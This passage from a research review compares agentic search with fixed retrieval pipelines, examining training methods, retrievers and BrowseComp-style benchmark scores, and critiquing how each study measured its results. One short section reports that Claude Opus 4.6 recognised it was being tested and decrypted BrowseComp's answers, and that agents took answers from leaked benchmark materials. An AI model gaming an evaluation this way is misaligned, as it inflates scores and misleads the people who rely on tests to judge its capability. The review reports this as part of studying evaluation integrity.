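| β-GRPO, 3B | 21.1 → 19.9 | 42.0 → 34.7 | 30.9 → 34.4 | 2.45 → 2.15 |
| HiPRAG, 3B | 6.1 → 4.9 | 47.5 → 38.1 | 59.3 → 64.1 | 2.45 → 1.75 |
| HiPRAG, 7B | 5.2 → 2.3 | 43.3 → 32.6 | 61.2 → 67.2 | – |
| SAAS, 7B | 18.9 → 6.3 | – | 42.9 → 48.7 | 1.25 → 0.97 |
| MetaRAG, 7B | – | – | 39.6 → 45.4 | 2.61 → 1.74 |

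The rows aren't comparable. HiPRAG's accuracy is high partly because it counts any answer that contains the reference answer as correct. β-GRPO and MetaRAG require an exact match, and SAAS uses a language model as the judge. The search counts for β-GRPO come from the HiPRAG experiments. For Search-R1 models of the same size, one paper reports 2.61 searches per question and another reports 1.25.

The over-search rates differ because the papers measure over-search differently. HiPRAG's check gives the model only the search query, so it misses searches for information already in an earlier passage, unless the model also knows that information from memory. The check in *Search Wisely* keeps the earlier text and can catch these searches. SAAS's rate in the table counts only searches made after the evidence was sufficient. Wu and colleagues describe HiPRAG as cutting over-search from over 27% to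 2.3%, but those figures come from two different tests. Their own baseline, measured in the same way as the 2.3%, was 5.2%.

Both HiPRAG and MetaRAG were also run with a reward for avoiding only one kind of error.

| Version, 3B | Accuracy | Effect on searching |
|---|---|---|
| HiPRAG, over-search only | 58.8% | Under-search 52.7% |
| HiPRAG, under-search only | 63.3% | Under-search 16.9% |
| HiPRAG, both | 64.1% | Under-search 38.1% |
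| MetaRAG, over-search only | 41.3% | 1.33 searches per question |
| MetaRAG, under-search only | 42.4% | 2.56 searches per question |
| MetaRAG, both | 41.7% | 1.60 searches per question |

Correcting under-search accounts for most of the gain in accuracy. HiPRAG with only the over-search check was slightly less accurate than with neither check (59.3%), because the model searched less. For MetaRAG, correcting under-search alone gave the highest accuracy of the three but needed 60% more searches than the full method. Penalising unnecessary searches mainly saves money and time.

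MetaRAG's belief reward cut searches by a quarter and left accuracy about the same. Without it, accuracy was 41.9% with 2.14 searches per question. The reduction is useful, but it doesn't explain why MetaRAG is more accurate than competing methods. Assessing proposed actions probably explains more, since removing that step lowered accuracy to 40.4%.

SAAS saved the most searches in its own comparison, but the effect on accuracy varied a lot by dataset. On TriviaQA, the 7-billion-parameter version matched HiPRAG's 74.0% accuracy with 0.56 searches per question instead of 2.04. On Natural Questions, it made 0.74 searches per question instead of 1.96, but its accuracy was 47.8%, against 56.0% for HiPRAG, so some of the searches it skipped must have been useful. It also still searched on 45.9% of the questions it could have answered unaided, though this was far below Search-R1's 82.8% and HiPRAG's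 100%.

Qi and colleagues tested whether training makes models better at recognizing what they know. They measured how well the probability a model assigns to its own text separates questions it can answer from those it can't, where a score of 50 is no better than guessing. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model scored 59.5. Search-R1 and HiPRAG scored lower, so ordinary search training had made this probability a weaker signal. MetaRAG scored 60.2, barely above the untrained model.

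None of these methods trains a model to search when the facts it remembers may be out of date. The training questions and the 2018 copy of Wikipedia stay fixed, so a fact that the model remembers correctly at one step of training is still correct at the next. A model that learns to skip searches under these conditions may well learn to skip them for facts that change, such as who coaches a football team or who is prime minister.

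### Where the model practises

Agents trained to answer Wikipedia questions with a handful of searches, such as Search-R1, generalize poorly to deep research tasks. Training on those tasks directly is expensive, because one attempt can take more than 100 searches. *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, from the Allen Institute for AI, puts a single training run at roughly 10 million queries. Search companies charge for each query. They also limit how many a customer can send per second, so adding computers eventually stops speeding up training.

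*DR Tulu 2* (Chen, Faria and colleagues, December 2026) introduced an agent that never searched the live web in training. It practised on a private search engine built by the team's program, DR-Anything. The program starts with a collection of documents and as few as 100 seeds, such as names or user queries. An existing research agent explores the collection from each seed, then writes a question and a way to check the answer. DR-Anything then predicts what an agent would search for when working on these questions, and downloads the matching web pages once. The simulated search returns real pages from this stored collection.

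They built three such environments, for general web search, finance and science, and compared agents trained in them with agents trained on the live web. They tested both kinds of agent on the live web.

| | Untrained | Trained on the live web | Trained in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the live web | 27.5% | 35.4% | 38.2% |
| Search fees for training | – | $4,548 | $17.52 |
| Average wait for searches per attempt | – | 186 seconds | 0.8 seconds |

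Chen and colleagues conclude that training in simulation does not reduce accuracy, and this seems right. It is less clear from a gap of 2.8 points that simulation improves accuracy. Earlier work had found that agents trained on local collections did worse on the real web. The findings may differ because of the collections used, since with the same questions, adding the downloaded pages gave better results than using a fixed collection such as Wikipedia.

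Cheap searches also allow longer training attempts. The final model, DR-Tulu2-4B, trained with up to 150 tool calls per attempt and a context window of 128,000 tokens, while some earlier open agents had as few as ten calls. It has 4 billion parameters and learned by reinforcement learning alone, without copying a larger model. It scored 44.6% on BrowseComp, 57.8% on FinSearchComp (finance) and 39.0% on FrontierScience-Research. Its average over ten tests was 49.3%, compared with 39.6% for the best earlier open agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, which is nearly ten times its size. Qwen3.5-397B, a general model almost 100 times its size, was only 0.9 points ahead. DR-Tulu2-4B led the open research agents on every test except BrowseComp-Plus, where Le Fil IA's *DR Tulu 2* (2026), an AI-written news summary, gives it 53.1% and the leader 53.6%.

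Surprisingly, an agent trained with a weaker retriever searched more persistently and did better on the live web than one trained with a stronger retriever. If the first query nearly always works during training, a model gets little practice at recovering from failed searches. Persistence is useful on deep research tasks, but on an easy question it would lead to over-search.

### Training the retriever for the agent

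The retriever can also learn from the agent. Most agents use a general-purpose retriever, which returns passages similar to the query, but a similar passage can still mislead the model. In *Agentic-R*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a retriever on what happened after the model read each passage.

The retriever learned from queries that an agent had written, each with 20 candidate passages. A large model scored how relevant each passage was to the query. The agent then continued from the query with each passage in turn, which showed whether that passage led to the right final answer. The retriever learned to rank a passage that was highly relevant and led to the right answer above the others. In an earlier round of training, leaving out the relevance score lowered average accuracy by 1.7 points, and leaving out the answer check lowered it by 1.1.

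Training alternated between the agent and the retriever. The agent learned to search with the current retriever, and the retriever then learned from the improved agent's queries. A third round brought no further gain.

With Agentic-R as its retriever, a 7-billion-parameter agent averaged 45.0% over the same seven datasets that Search-R1 used. It averaged 41.7% with E5, the general-purpose retriever that Agentic-R started from, and 41.8% with REPLUG, a retriever trained for single-search systems. This comparison favours Agentic-R somewhat, because the agent was trained with an earlier version of it. Two agents trained without Agentic-R scored about two points higher with it than with their next-best retriever, which is probably a better estimate of the gain from swapping it into an existing system.

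The agent also took fewer search turns with Agentic-R than with REPLUG, about 10% fewer on HotpotQA and 15% fewer on TriviaQA. It was not penalized for searching, so it probably searched less because it more often found what it needed on the first try.

Liu and colleagues found that agents trained with a better retriever became better agents, which seems to contradict the result from DR Tulu 2, but the two tests were very different. Liu's agent could search at most five times and was tested on the same Wikipedia collection it had trained on, so persistent searching could not help much. DR-Tulu2-4B could make up to 150 tool calls and was tested with a search engine it had never used.

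## Comparisons on everyday and multi-step questions

Search-o1 and Search-R1 were compared with a weak baseline, a single plain search whose results went straight to the model. An enhanced pipeline is a fairer baseline. In a study published in July 2026, Ferrazzi and colleagues compared an agent with a pipeline that had a router, a HyDE rewriter and a reranker. The agent's only tool was retrieval. It could write its own query, search again or answer, and it never took more than three turns.

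The four datasets were Natural Questions, the claim-checking test FEVER, FiQA and CQADupStack-English. FiQA has questions about finance. In CQADupStack-English, people ask about English grammar, and the system has to find earlier forum posts that asked the same thing. The average query has only 1.2 to 2.6 relevant documents, depending on the dataset, and none of the datasets is built around chains of facts.

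### An agent against an enhanced pipeline

The first test was whether each system searched only when it should. Ferrazzi and colleagues mixed queries that suited the collection with an equal number of off-topic ones and scored the decisions by F1, which combines recall (the share of suitable queries that led to a search) and precision (the share of searches that were for suitable queries). The agent did slightly better than the router on finance (98.8 against 95.7) and grammar (99.8 against 96.6), but much worse on FEVER (64.6 against 87.9).

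The paper explains the FEVER result by saying that the agent often searched when it should not have. Its own numbers show the opposite. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, so precision can be worked out from the other two:

P = (F1 × R) / (2R − F1) = (0.646 × 0.493) / (0.986 − 0.646) ≈ 0.94

About 94% of the agent's searches were therefore for suitable queries. But it searched too little, looking up only 49 of every 100 claims that called for a search, along with about 3 of every 100 off-topic queries. The baseline that always searches confirms this reading, because its recall of 100 and F1 of 66.7 match the formula's result when half of all searches are for suitable queries.

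The agent skipped searches even though its instructions included a warning that its knowledge might be outdated. Some of those searches may have been unnecessary, because FEVER's claims are about facts on Wikipedia, many of which a model can recall without searching. This test did not measure whether the agent's verdicts were right.

The next two tests measured how well each system ranked the relevant documents. The scores are NDCG@10 out of 100.

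| | FiQA | CQADupStack | Natural Questions | FEVER | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rewriting test** | | | | | |
| Original question | 45.3 | 45.8 | 43.7 | 66.2 | 50.3 |
| Pipeline with rewriter | 43.5 | 42.8 | 43.9 | 81.1 | 52.8 |
| Agent | 43.2 | 44.3 | 51.7 | 83.1 | 55.6 |
| **Reranking test** | | | | | |
| Original question | 45.0 | 46.0 | – | – | 45.5 |
| Pipeline with rewriter and reranker | 51.0 | 48.0 | – | – | 49.5 |
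| Agent, free to search again | 43.4 | 44.4 | – | – | 43.9 |

The agent wrote better queries on average, but about 70% of its lead over the pipeline came from Natural Questions. On FiQA and CQADupStack, both systems' queries did worse than the original question. Ferrazzi and colleagues attribute the agent's lead to its flexibility, since the pipeline had to write an imaginary passage every time. The agent's instructions also asked for a passage, but it did not always write one. In a published example, it turned "Where should I park my rainy-day / emergency fund?" into a short query about the best places to keep an emergency fund for safety and liquidity.

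With a reranker, the pipeline moved ahead of the agent by 5.6 points. The agent had no reranker and was supposed to compensate by searching again when the results were poor, but it did so in only 10% of cases, and 53% of the documents it then retrieved were the same as before. Its scores were nearly the same as in the rewriting test, so the second searches achieved almost nothing. The agent's instructions, which told it not to repeat actions unnecessarily, may be partly to blame.

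The reranking test also left out Natural Questions and FEVER, where the agent had done best, because the agent would have taken more than seven days on each. An agent can also use a reranker, as CORE does. The result is therefore good evidence for reranking but weaker evidence against letting a model control the search.

Ferrazzi and colleagues then tested four sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3 on FiQA and had a language model judge the final answers. The table gives the percentage judged correct and complete.

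| Model size (parameters) | Enhanced pipeline | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 51.4 | 58.4 |
| 4 billion | 90.9 | 87.3 |
| 8 billion | 93.7 | 91.0 |
| 32 billion | 95.5 | 91.8 |

The paper concludes only that both systems improve at a similar rate as the model grows. But the pipeline also scored about three to four points higher with every model except the smallest. At 32 billion parameters, its lead is about 24 of the 648 questions.

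Ferrazzi and colleagues also report that the agent used 3.3 times the input tokens, 1.9 times the output tokens and 1.5 times the time. (Their detailed figures average slightly less, at about 3.2 times the input and 1.8 times the output.) With the 32-billion-parameter model on FiQA, for example, input rose from 1,743 to 4,766 tokens per question, and the time from 63 to 94 seconds. Reranking took at most 2% of the pipeline's time, while rewriting took nearly half. For someone building a system to answer questions like these, a reranker is the improvement that adds the least time.

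### Microsoft's agent for company documents

Larger gains come from a test with harder questions and longer documents. Suresh, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticRAG*, describe an agent that Microsoft built on top of its existing search engine for company files. The model has four tools:

- Search takes up to five queries at once and returns up to ten results for each, with short extracts.
- Find looks for words or phrases within one document.
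- Open shows up to 1,800 lines of a document, starting wherever the model chooses.
- Summarize records the findings so far, so that the harness can delete documents the model no longer needs.

The model can run the loop up to 15 times, but in the main test, BRIGHT, it averaged fewer than five tool calls per question. BRIGHT has 861 questions from Stack Exchange forums, and the relevant documents are web pages cited in highly rated answers. A question may describe a problem without using any of the terms on the page that explains it. The measure was recall@1, the share of relevant documents that the system ranked first.

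| System | Recall@1 |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's search engine, one search | 8.4% |
| BM25, one search | 11.4% |
| Best embedding retriever, one search | 27.8% |
| Agent with GPT-5-mini | 43.5% |
| Agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49.6% |

Suresh and colleagues describe the rise in recall from 8.4% to 49.6% as a 5.9-fold improvement from replacing a single search with an agent. That figure overstates the agent's benefit because the starting point was so low. The single search used Microsoft's search engine, which trades accuracy for speed and scale and did worse than BM25 on this test. Replacing it with the best embedding retriever would more than triple recall without any agent. Compared with that retriever, the agent improves recall 1.8-fold, or by 21.8 points.

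Even the 21.8-point difference does not isolate what repeated searching adds. The agent had to use the weaker search engine, which probably held it back. But it also had a strong language model to read the documents and choose which to put first, while the embedding retriever had no language model to do this. The paper includes systems in which a language model reranks a single list of results, but those use older models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. A fairer control would have Claude Sonnet 4.5 rerank the results of one good search.

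Removing individual tools made little difference. GPT-5-mini scored 43.3% without Summarize and 46.3% without the version of Find that searches by meaning. Both differences from the full set of tools are well within the margin of error, about eight points either way. Limiting the model to one query per search left recall about the same but raised the number of tool calls from 4.8 to 6.8, so sending several queries at once mainly saves steps.

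The agent used 52,300 tokens per question on BRIGHT, 2.6 times as many as a single search. On FinanceBench, a set of questions about company filings, it used 114,800 tokens, 7.8 times as many.

The FinanceBench filings average about 140 pages, and each of the 150 questions is about one filing. With GPT-5-mini, the agent answered 92% correctly. The same model answered 94% correctly when it received the pages containing the evidence, so searching led to about three fewer correct answers. The comparison is sound because the model and the questions were the same.

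Suresh and colleagues' comparison with fixed retrieval is not like for like. They report that their system scored 92%, which is 3.8 times the 24.24% they give for traditional RAG and 2.8 times the 32.71% they give for an earlier agent. Both lower figures come from *Keyword search is all you need*, an Amazon Web Services study by Subramanian, Akinfaderin and colleagues (2026). That study used a much older model (Claude 3 Sonnet), a different scoring method and only some of the questions. These differences, rather than retrieval, could explain much of the gap between 24% and 92%. Microsoft counted the tokens that a single search used on FinanceBench, but its accuracy table has no score for a single search with GPT-5-mini.

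The Amazon study does allow a comparison with the model held constant. Its agent could use only keyword search and other simple commands, while its fixed pipeline used embeddings. The agent still did better on FinanceBench, by about six points. (The text gives the agent's average as 30.40%. The 32.71% that Microsoft quotes matches the average of those three runs and a fourth, for which some of the filings were no longer available.)

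### Better queries or more searches

Unlike a single search, an agent like Microsoft's writes its own queries, sends several of them, reads the documents, and can then search again. A study of code search separates the effects of some of these differences. In *Small Agents with Semantic Search*, Lasbordes, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters to read a description of a software bug and find the files a programmer would need to change.

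The comparison covered four ways of searching. The two simplest used the whole fault description as one query, with either BM25 or colgrep, a search tool that matches by meaning. In the single-turn version of the agent, the model wrote its own queries, received one batch of results and then had to answer. In the multi-turn version, it could continue for up to ten turns. F1 here measures how well a method finds the right files without adding wrong ones, and each test has 300 faults.

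| Method | Searches per fault | F1, Python | F1, seven other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault description as query, BM25 | 1.00 | 53.7 | 34.8 |
| Fault description as query, colgrep | 1.00 | 59.7 | 46.8 |
| Agent, single turn | 2.00 | 61.9 | 51.3 |
| Agent, multiple turns | 2.06 | 67.3 | 53.4 |

The single-turn agent beat colgrep by 2.2 points on Python and 4.5 on the other languages. It could not use the results of one search to plan another, so this gain came from better queries and from sending two of them. The true gain is probably larger, because Lasbordes and colleagues used the known answers to pick the right files from the two simple methods' top ten results, which no real system could do.

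Further turns added 5.5 points on Python and 2.1 on the other languages, but the model ran almost no further searches. It spent those turns opening files to check them before it answered, so most of the gain in this case came from reading rather than repeated searching.

This does not show that repeated searching is useless in general. The training rewarded short runs, taking 1% off the reward for each turn after the second, up to 8%. A fault description also usually contains enough clues to find the file directly, whereas the recall notice in the valve example does not contain the director's name.

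Results from TREC, an annual evaluation of search systems run by the US standards agency NIST, also suggest that the first round of queries finds most of the relevant material. Wang, Conroy and colleagues, in *Laboratory for Analytic Sciences in TREC 2025 RAG and RAGTIME Tracks*, had GPT-4o split long, many-sided questions into smaller ones and searched for them together. In a second version, the program used key facts from the results to search again. Recall@100 fell from 20.7% to 19.1%, and the team judged the second round not worth its time and cost. That judgment seems a little harsh, because the second round improved the order of the top results, raising NDCG@30 from 55.5 to 66.9.

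The same team also compared a single agent with groups of agents that divided the work. One group, instructed to do a second round of research, used nine times as many input tokens as the single agent and took three times as long. It scored higher on factual consistency but lower on relevance, support for its statements and citation accuracy. But the group relied partly on a weaker model, so the extra round may not have caused the differences in scores.

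### Searching compared with oracle retrieval

In *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*, Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues (2026) report that searching step by step can do better than oracle retrieval, even though oracle retrieval should be the upper limit for any search system. They tested eleven models on 1,186 chemistry questions that take one to four hops.

In the search condition, the program always ran one search using the original question. The model then wrote a partial answer and chose either to finish or to search again, up to a total of five searches. This is close to model-driven search, except that the model couldn't skip the first search. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the models.

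| Model | Closed-book | Oracle | Oracle, reasoning step by step | Repeated search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.3 | 56.3 | 78.1 | 82.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, standard | 37.5 | 68.1 | 81.5 | 84.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning | 39.8 | 73.3 | 83.2 | 86.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.0 | 73.9 | – | 87.7 |
| Average of all eleven | 37.2 | 69.1 | – | 80.9 |

Every model did better with repeated search than with oracle evidence, with gains ranging from 2.7 points for Mistral Large to 25.6 points for GPT-4o. Astaraki and colleagues conclude that the timing of retrieval can matter more than having complete evidence. They suggest that taking in a little evidence at a time avoids overloading the model.

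The fourth column suggests a simpler explanation, that models answer more accurately when they write out intermediate steps. GPT-4o wrote an average of ten tokens in the ordinary oracle condition, just enough for the answer. With repeated search, it wrote 449, including partial answers along the way. The researchers reran three models with the same oracle evidence and an instruction to reason step by step. GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 21.8 points without any searching, which is 85% of the original gain. For the two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the shares were 81% and 78%.

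That leaves repeated search with an advantage of about three to four points. Longer output alone doesn't explain this advantage, because the standard version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote fewer tokens when searching (715) than when reasoning over oracle evidence (910).

Overload probably doesn't explain the rest. The labelled paragraphs average 188 tokens, so even a four-hop question comes with only about 750 tokens of evidence. A model late in its search has about 18 passages of up to 220 words each, several times as much text. The extra text may have helped, for example by giving another name for a chemical when the labelled paragraph did not. Researchers could test whether timing matters by giving a model the same labelled paragraphs one hop at a time, which Astaraki and colleagues did not do.

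The study also didn't include an ordinary single search, so it doesn't measure the gap between fixed retrieval and model-driven search. That gap is probably wider than three or four points, because the tests on MultiHop-RAG showed that a single search rarely finds every document needed to answer a multi-hop question.

Mistral Large answered 13.8% of the questions correctly only when it searched repeatedly and about 11% correctly only when it was given the oracle evidence, so its overall gain from searching was small.

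On questions that the models could not answer unaided, average accuracy fell from 77.9% when the searches found something on every hop to 49.2% when they missed at least one. But in 87% of wrong answers, the correct answer appeared somewhere in the retrieved text and the model chose something else or gave a vague reply, so more searching would not have fixed most of these errors.

Stopping too early reduced accuracy more than stopping too late. Accuracy was 61.5% when models answered before they had enough evidence, 73.2% when they kept searching after they had enough, and 74.2% when they answered at the right time. This agrees with the training experiments, in which correcting under-search improved accuracy more than correcting over-search.

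The models wrote far more when they searched repeatedly than when they were given oracle evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5's output rose from 552 to 3,525 tokens per question, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 1,184 to 7,215.

### Small models and graph-based indexes

Linking documents before anyone asks a question could make some repeated searches unnecessary. In a graph-based index, a program connects related passages, such as those that mention the same person. A single search could then follow the link from the recalled valve to its supplier's contact page. Fan, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need GraphRAG?*, compared plain and graph-based indexes, each with a single search and with several search agents.

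Their results for the plain index are useful on their own because all the systems searched the same copy of Wikipedia. The table shows word-overlap F1 scores for a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search | 39.3 | 61.1 | 20.1 | 29.1 |
| Search-o1 | 36.5 | 59.7 | 39.1 | 17.5 |
| Search-R1 | 47.3 | 59.2 | 37.1 | 16.0 |
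| GraphSearch | 8.7 | 13.1 | 6.0 | 2.4 |

Search-o1 scored slightly lower than a single search on the two single-fact datasets and nearly twice as high on HotpotQA. Fan and colleagues trained Search-R1 on questions from Natural Questions, which may partly explain its lead on that dataset. Both agents appear to do much worse than a single search on MuSiQue. That result looks doubtful because the single-search system scored nine points higher on MuSiQue than on HotpotQA, which is generally easier.

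The results differ on the paper's main measure, which counts an answer as correct if the reference answer appears anywhere in it, so longer answers have an advantage. GraphSearch, an agent that splits a question into parts and checks its evidence, scores highest of the three agents on five of six datasets, with 58.3% on Natural Questions. Its very low F1 scores suggest that it did so partly by writing long answers. On the same measure, Search-o1 scores below a single search on four of the six datasets.

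With a single search, the graph-based indexes beat the plain one by an average of 27 points on multi-hop questions. However, Fan and colleagues built the graph-based indexes from the documents supplied with the test questions, while the plain retriever searched all of Wikipedia. Using a much smaller collection, chosen to suit the questions, would raise any retriever's score. The experiment therefore can't show how much the links helped, or whether they can replace repeated searching.

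### Which questions show a gap

For questions that one short document can answer, these comparisons show no consistent advantage for model-driven search. The enhanced pipeline gave better answers on FiQA, and Search-o1 gained nothing on Natural Questions or TriviaQA. In the Amazon study, the fixed pipeline did at least as well as the agent on all five collections other than FinanceBench. On a set of essays, the pipeline scored 0.73 out of 1 and the agent scored 0.58, but the two were nearly equal on technical documents about the Solana blockchain. The agent's lack of embedding search probably hurt it most on the essays, where a question and its answer may use different words.

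Microsoft's agent seems to be an exception. On WixQA, a set of customer support questions that one article can usually answer, it scored 0.96 out of 1 for factual accuracy, compared with 0.85 for the best single search. Suresh and colleagues attribute this lead to the need to combine several articles. But the lead grew from 0.11 to 0.17 on a second set of WixQA questions, where only 14% needed more than one article, compared with 27% in the first set. The single-search systems on the second set used GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, while the agent used the newer GPT-5-mini, so the choice of model may explain much of the difference.

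The gap between fixed retrieval and model-driven search is clearest when a system needs one document to find the next. Search-o1 had already shown this with a larger model, and with a 7-billion-parameter model it scored nearly twice as high as a single search on HotpotQA. However, small models do not reliably benefit from model-driven search without training, as the Search-R1 comparison also showed.

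Model-driven search can outperform fixed retrieval on long documents and indirect questions, even when the answer doesn't require linking several facts. A FinanceBench question is about a single filing, but the right figure may be anywhere in 140 pages, and an agent can look through the document instead of relying on a few chunks. On BRIGHT, the model can work out what a question is about and search for that. In both cases, some of the benefit comes from reading and from better queries, which a fixed pipeline could partly copy.

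Questions with many relevant documents are harder for agents. In the part of BRIGHT about the programming language Pony, the average question has about seven relevant documents. Microsoft's agent reached a recall@1 of 7.1% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.8% with GPT-5-mini, while BM25 got 5.4%. The maximum is only about 14%, because the first result can be only one of the seven documents. The agent also fell short in the top three results, where a perfect system would find about 43% of the relevant documents. It found 18.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 6.2% with GPT-5-mini. Suresh and colleagues say that their agent tends to read a few promising documents closely when it should search more widely.

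In trials before release, Microsoft used a router to send complex questions to the agent and simple ones to ordinary RAG, which answers faster. Suresh and colleagues describe the early signs as good but give no figures. No study here compares a pipeline with a good reranker to an agent using the same reranker and model on questions that need a chain of documents, though that comparison would be the most useful to a builder. Ferrazzi and colleagues tested a strong pipeline but didn't use chained questions, and the studies that did use them compared their agents with plain search or oracle evidence.

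## Comparisons on deep research tasks

Model-driven search should have its largest advantage on deep research tasks, because their questions usually describe something without naming it. The best-known test is BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that OpenAI released in April 2025. The question writers started with a short answer and worked back to a list of clues, each of which fits many people, places or events, so the answer is hard to find but easy to check. On the BrowseComp question about the mountain bluebird, Kimi K2.6 needed 37 searches to reach Idaho, although anyone can confirm Idaho's state bird in seconds.

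Early models could answer few BrowseComp questions without searching. Wizwand's *General AI Assistant Reasoning on BrowseComp*, a table of published results, lists 6.1% for OpenAI's o4-mini answering directly and 51.5% for OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web. These are different systems, so searching may not account for the whole gap. In November 2025, Wizwand's *Web Browsing and Navigation on BrowseComp* listed 54.9% for GPT-5 and 68.9% for OpenAI's ChatGPT agent. Later models can answer more of the test from memory, up to 44.5% according to LiveBrowseComp, a newer test.

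### Scores in late 2026

Leading models now answer about nine in ten BrowseComp questions correctly. The table combines figures from OpenAI, the trade magazine R&D World (2026) and Steel, a site that tracks developers' reported scores. Some developers also ran several copies of a model in parallel and combined the copies' work.

| Model | Reported | One agent | Several agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 91.5% | – |
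| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 91.2% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 90.8% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 90.4% | 92.2% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 88.0% | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 84.3% | 88.5% |
| AREX-2 (27 billion parameters) | September 2026 | 84.0% | – |

These scores depend on how much work the developer allows and how the harness manages the context. Claude Opus 5 had a budget of 10 million tokens, and AREX-2 could take up to 1,500 turns. Qwen3.5-397B scored 78.6% when its harness discarded old history and 69.0% with a simpler method. In the experiments on context management described earlier, the same model never exceeded 46.6%. A BrowseComp score therefore measures the model together with its harness and budget, and a gap of a point or two is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

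The scores also can't show how much better model-driven search is than fixed retrieval, because every system in the table controls its own searches. The systems use different search engines, and the web changes between tests.

### Benchmark answers on the web

A search agent can also come across the answers to the test in its search results. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) explains that BrowseComp answers have leaked onto the web through academic papers, blog posts and GitHub issues. In some cases, Claude Opus 4.6 recognized the test and decrypted its answers.

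According to pkm-wiki's summary of the post, Anthropic identified 11 of 1,266 problems where a group of agents got the answer from benchmark materials. If the agents would otherwise have failed all 11, the leaks raised the score by 0.9 points. That is too little to explain the rise from about 50% to 90%, but more than GPT-6 Astra's lead over Claude Opus 5. Other models may have benefited more or less, and the count includes only the cases that Anthropic found. An agent that searches more has more chances to find a leaked answer.

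### A fixed collection with labelled evidence

Researchers can avoid both the changing web and the leaks by giving every system the same closed collection to search. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) provides one for 830 of the BrowseComp questions, with 100,195 web documents averaging about 5,200 words each.

Chen and colleagues began by giving OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and asking it to find web pages that supported every clue. It produced no usable evidence for 124 of the 1,266 questions, and for another 137 the team failed to download one or more of the pages. Fourteen university students then spent over 400 hours checking the remaining 1,005. They marked the text that supported each clue and searched for at least 20 minutes when something was missing. The 830 questions that passed have an average of 6.1 evidence documents each. On average, 2.9 of these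 also contain the final answer, and the team calls them gold documents. A gold document can imply the answer without stating it. For example, if the question asks how many papers someone has published, a list of seven papers counts.

The collection also needed misleading documents, or finding the evidence would have been too easy. GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler queries, and the team added the pages that Google returned for them. These pages share topics and names with the clues but do not support the answer.

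The selection probably makes BrowseComp-Plus easier than BrowseComp, because it leaves out questions whose evidence neither o3 nor the students could find even when they knew the answer. Scores on the two tests are therefore not directly comparable.

Because the evidence documents were labelled, Chen and colleagues could measure how many of them a single search finds. They used the whole question as the query and tested BM25, ReasonIR (an embedding retriever trained for questions that need reasoning), and three sizes of Qwen3-Embedding. The table gives the share of evidence documents each retriever found.

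| Retriever | Top 5 results | Top 100 | Top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 1.2% | 4.7% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 6.2% | 26.5% | 59.7% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 9.8% | 40.2% | 71.8% |
| ReasonIR-8B | 12.2% | 43.6% | 73.9% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 14.5% | 47.7% | 76.7% |

### One search against twenty-two

GPT-5 searched the same collection with Qwen3-Embedding-8B and chose its own queries. It made an average of 21.74 searches and received five results each time, or about 109 results in total. It found 79.0% of the evidence and answered 70.1% of the questions correctly. A single search with the whole question returned nearly as many results, 100, but found only 47.7% of the evidence.

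GPT-5's advantage in choosing queries is probably larger than that, because its 109 results include repeats, while a single search returns 100 different documents. But the figures are averages. GPT-5 could search longer on a hard question and stop early on an easy one, whereas the single search always returned 100 results.

A model can also find the right document without seeing the part that contains the answer. To save money, Chen and colleagues showed the models only the first 512 tokens of each result. For 13.5% of the questions, none of the gold documents contains the answer in those tokens.

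The comparison covers the evidence found, not the accuracy of answers, because no model answered the questions from a single search. Its fixed retrieval is also basic. A pipeline could have split each question into several queries, as GPT-4o did when the team collected the misleading pages, and combined the results. It still couldn't have searched for a name it hadn't yet discovered, but it would probably have found more evidence than a single query containing every clue.

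Retrieving more documents is another option. The top 1,000 results of a single search contain 76.7% of the evidence, close to what GPT-5 found. At 512 tokens each, they would take 512,000 tokens, about half the context window of GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. A current model could therefore read them all at once, though most would be distracting. Chen and colleagues did not test this.

Fixed retrieval would work less well on a larger collection. When the researchers added educational web pages to bring the total to 9.8 million documents, the share of evidence in the top 1,000 results fell from 76.7% to 64.2%, and the share in the top 100 fell from 47.7% to 37.6%. The paper describes the new collection as about 10 times larger, but its own counts make it nearly 100 times larger. The researchers did not test GPT-5 on this collection, so its lead there is unknown.

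### Why some agents find so much more

All the agents below used the same harness and could search with either BM25 or Qwen3-Embedding-8B. The last two columns are for Qwen3-Embedding-8B.

| Model | Accuracy, BM25 | Accuracy, Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Evidence found | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 79.0% | 21.7 |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 73.2% | 24.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, high effort | 28.7% | 42.9% | 52.6% | 18.4 |
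| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3% | 36.8% | 47.3% | 9.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 50.8% | 10.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 36.9% | 8.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 28.7% | 35.3% | 6.0 |
| Search-R1-32B | 3.9% | 10.4% | 10.2% | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 7.8% | 0.9 |

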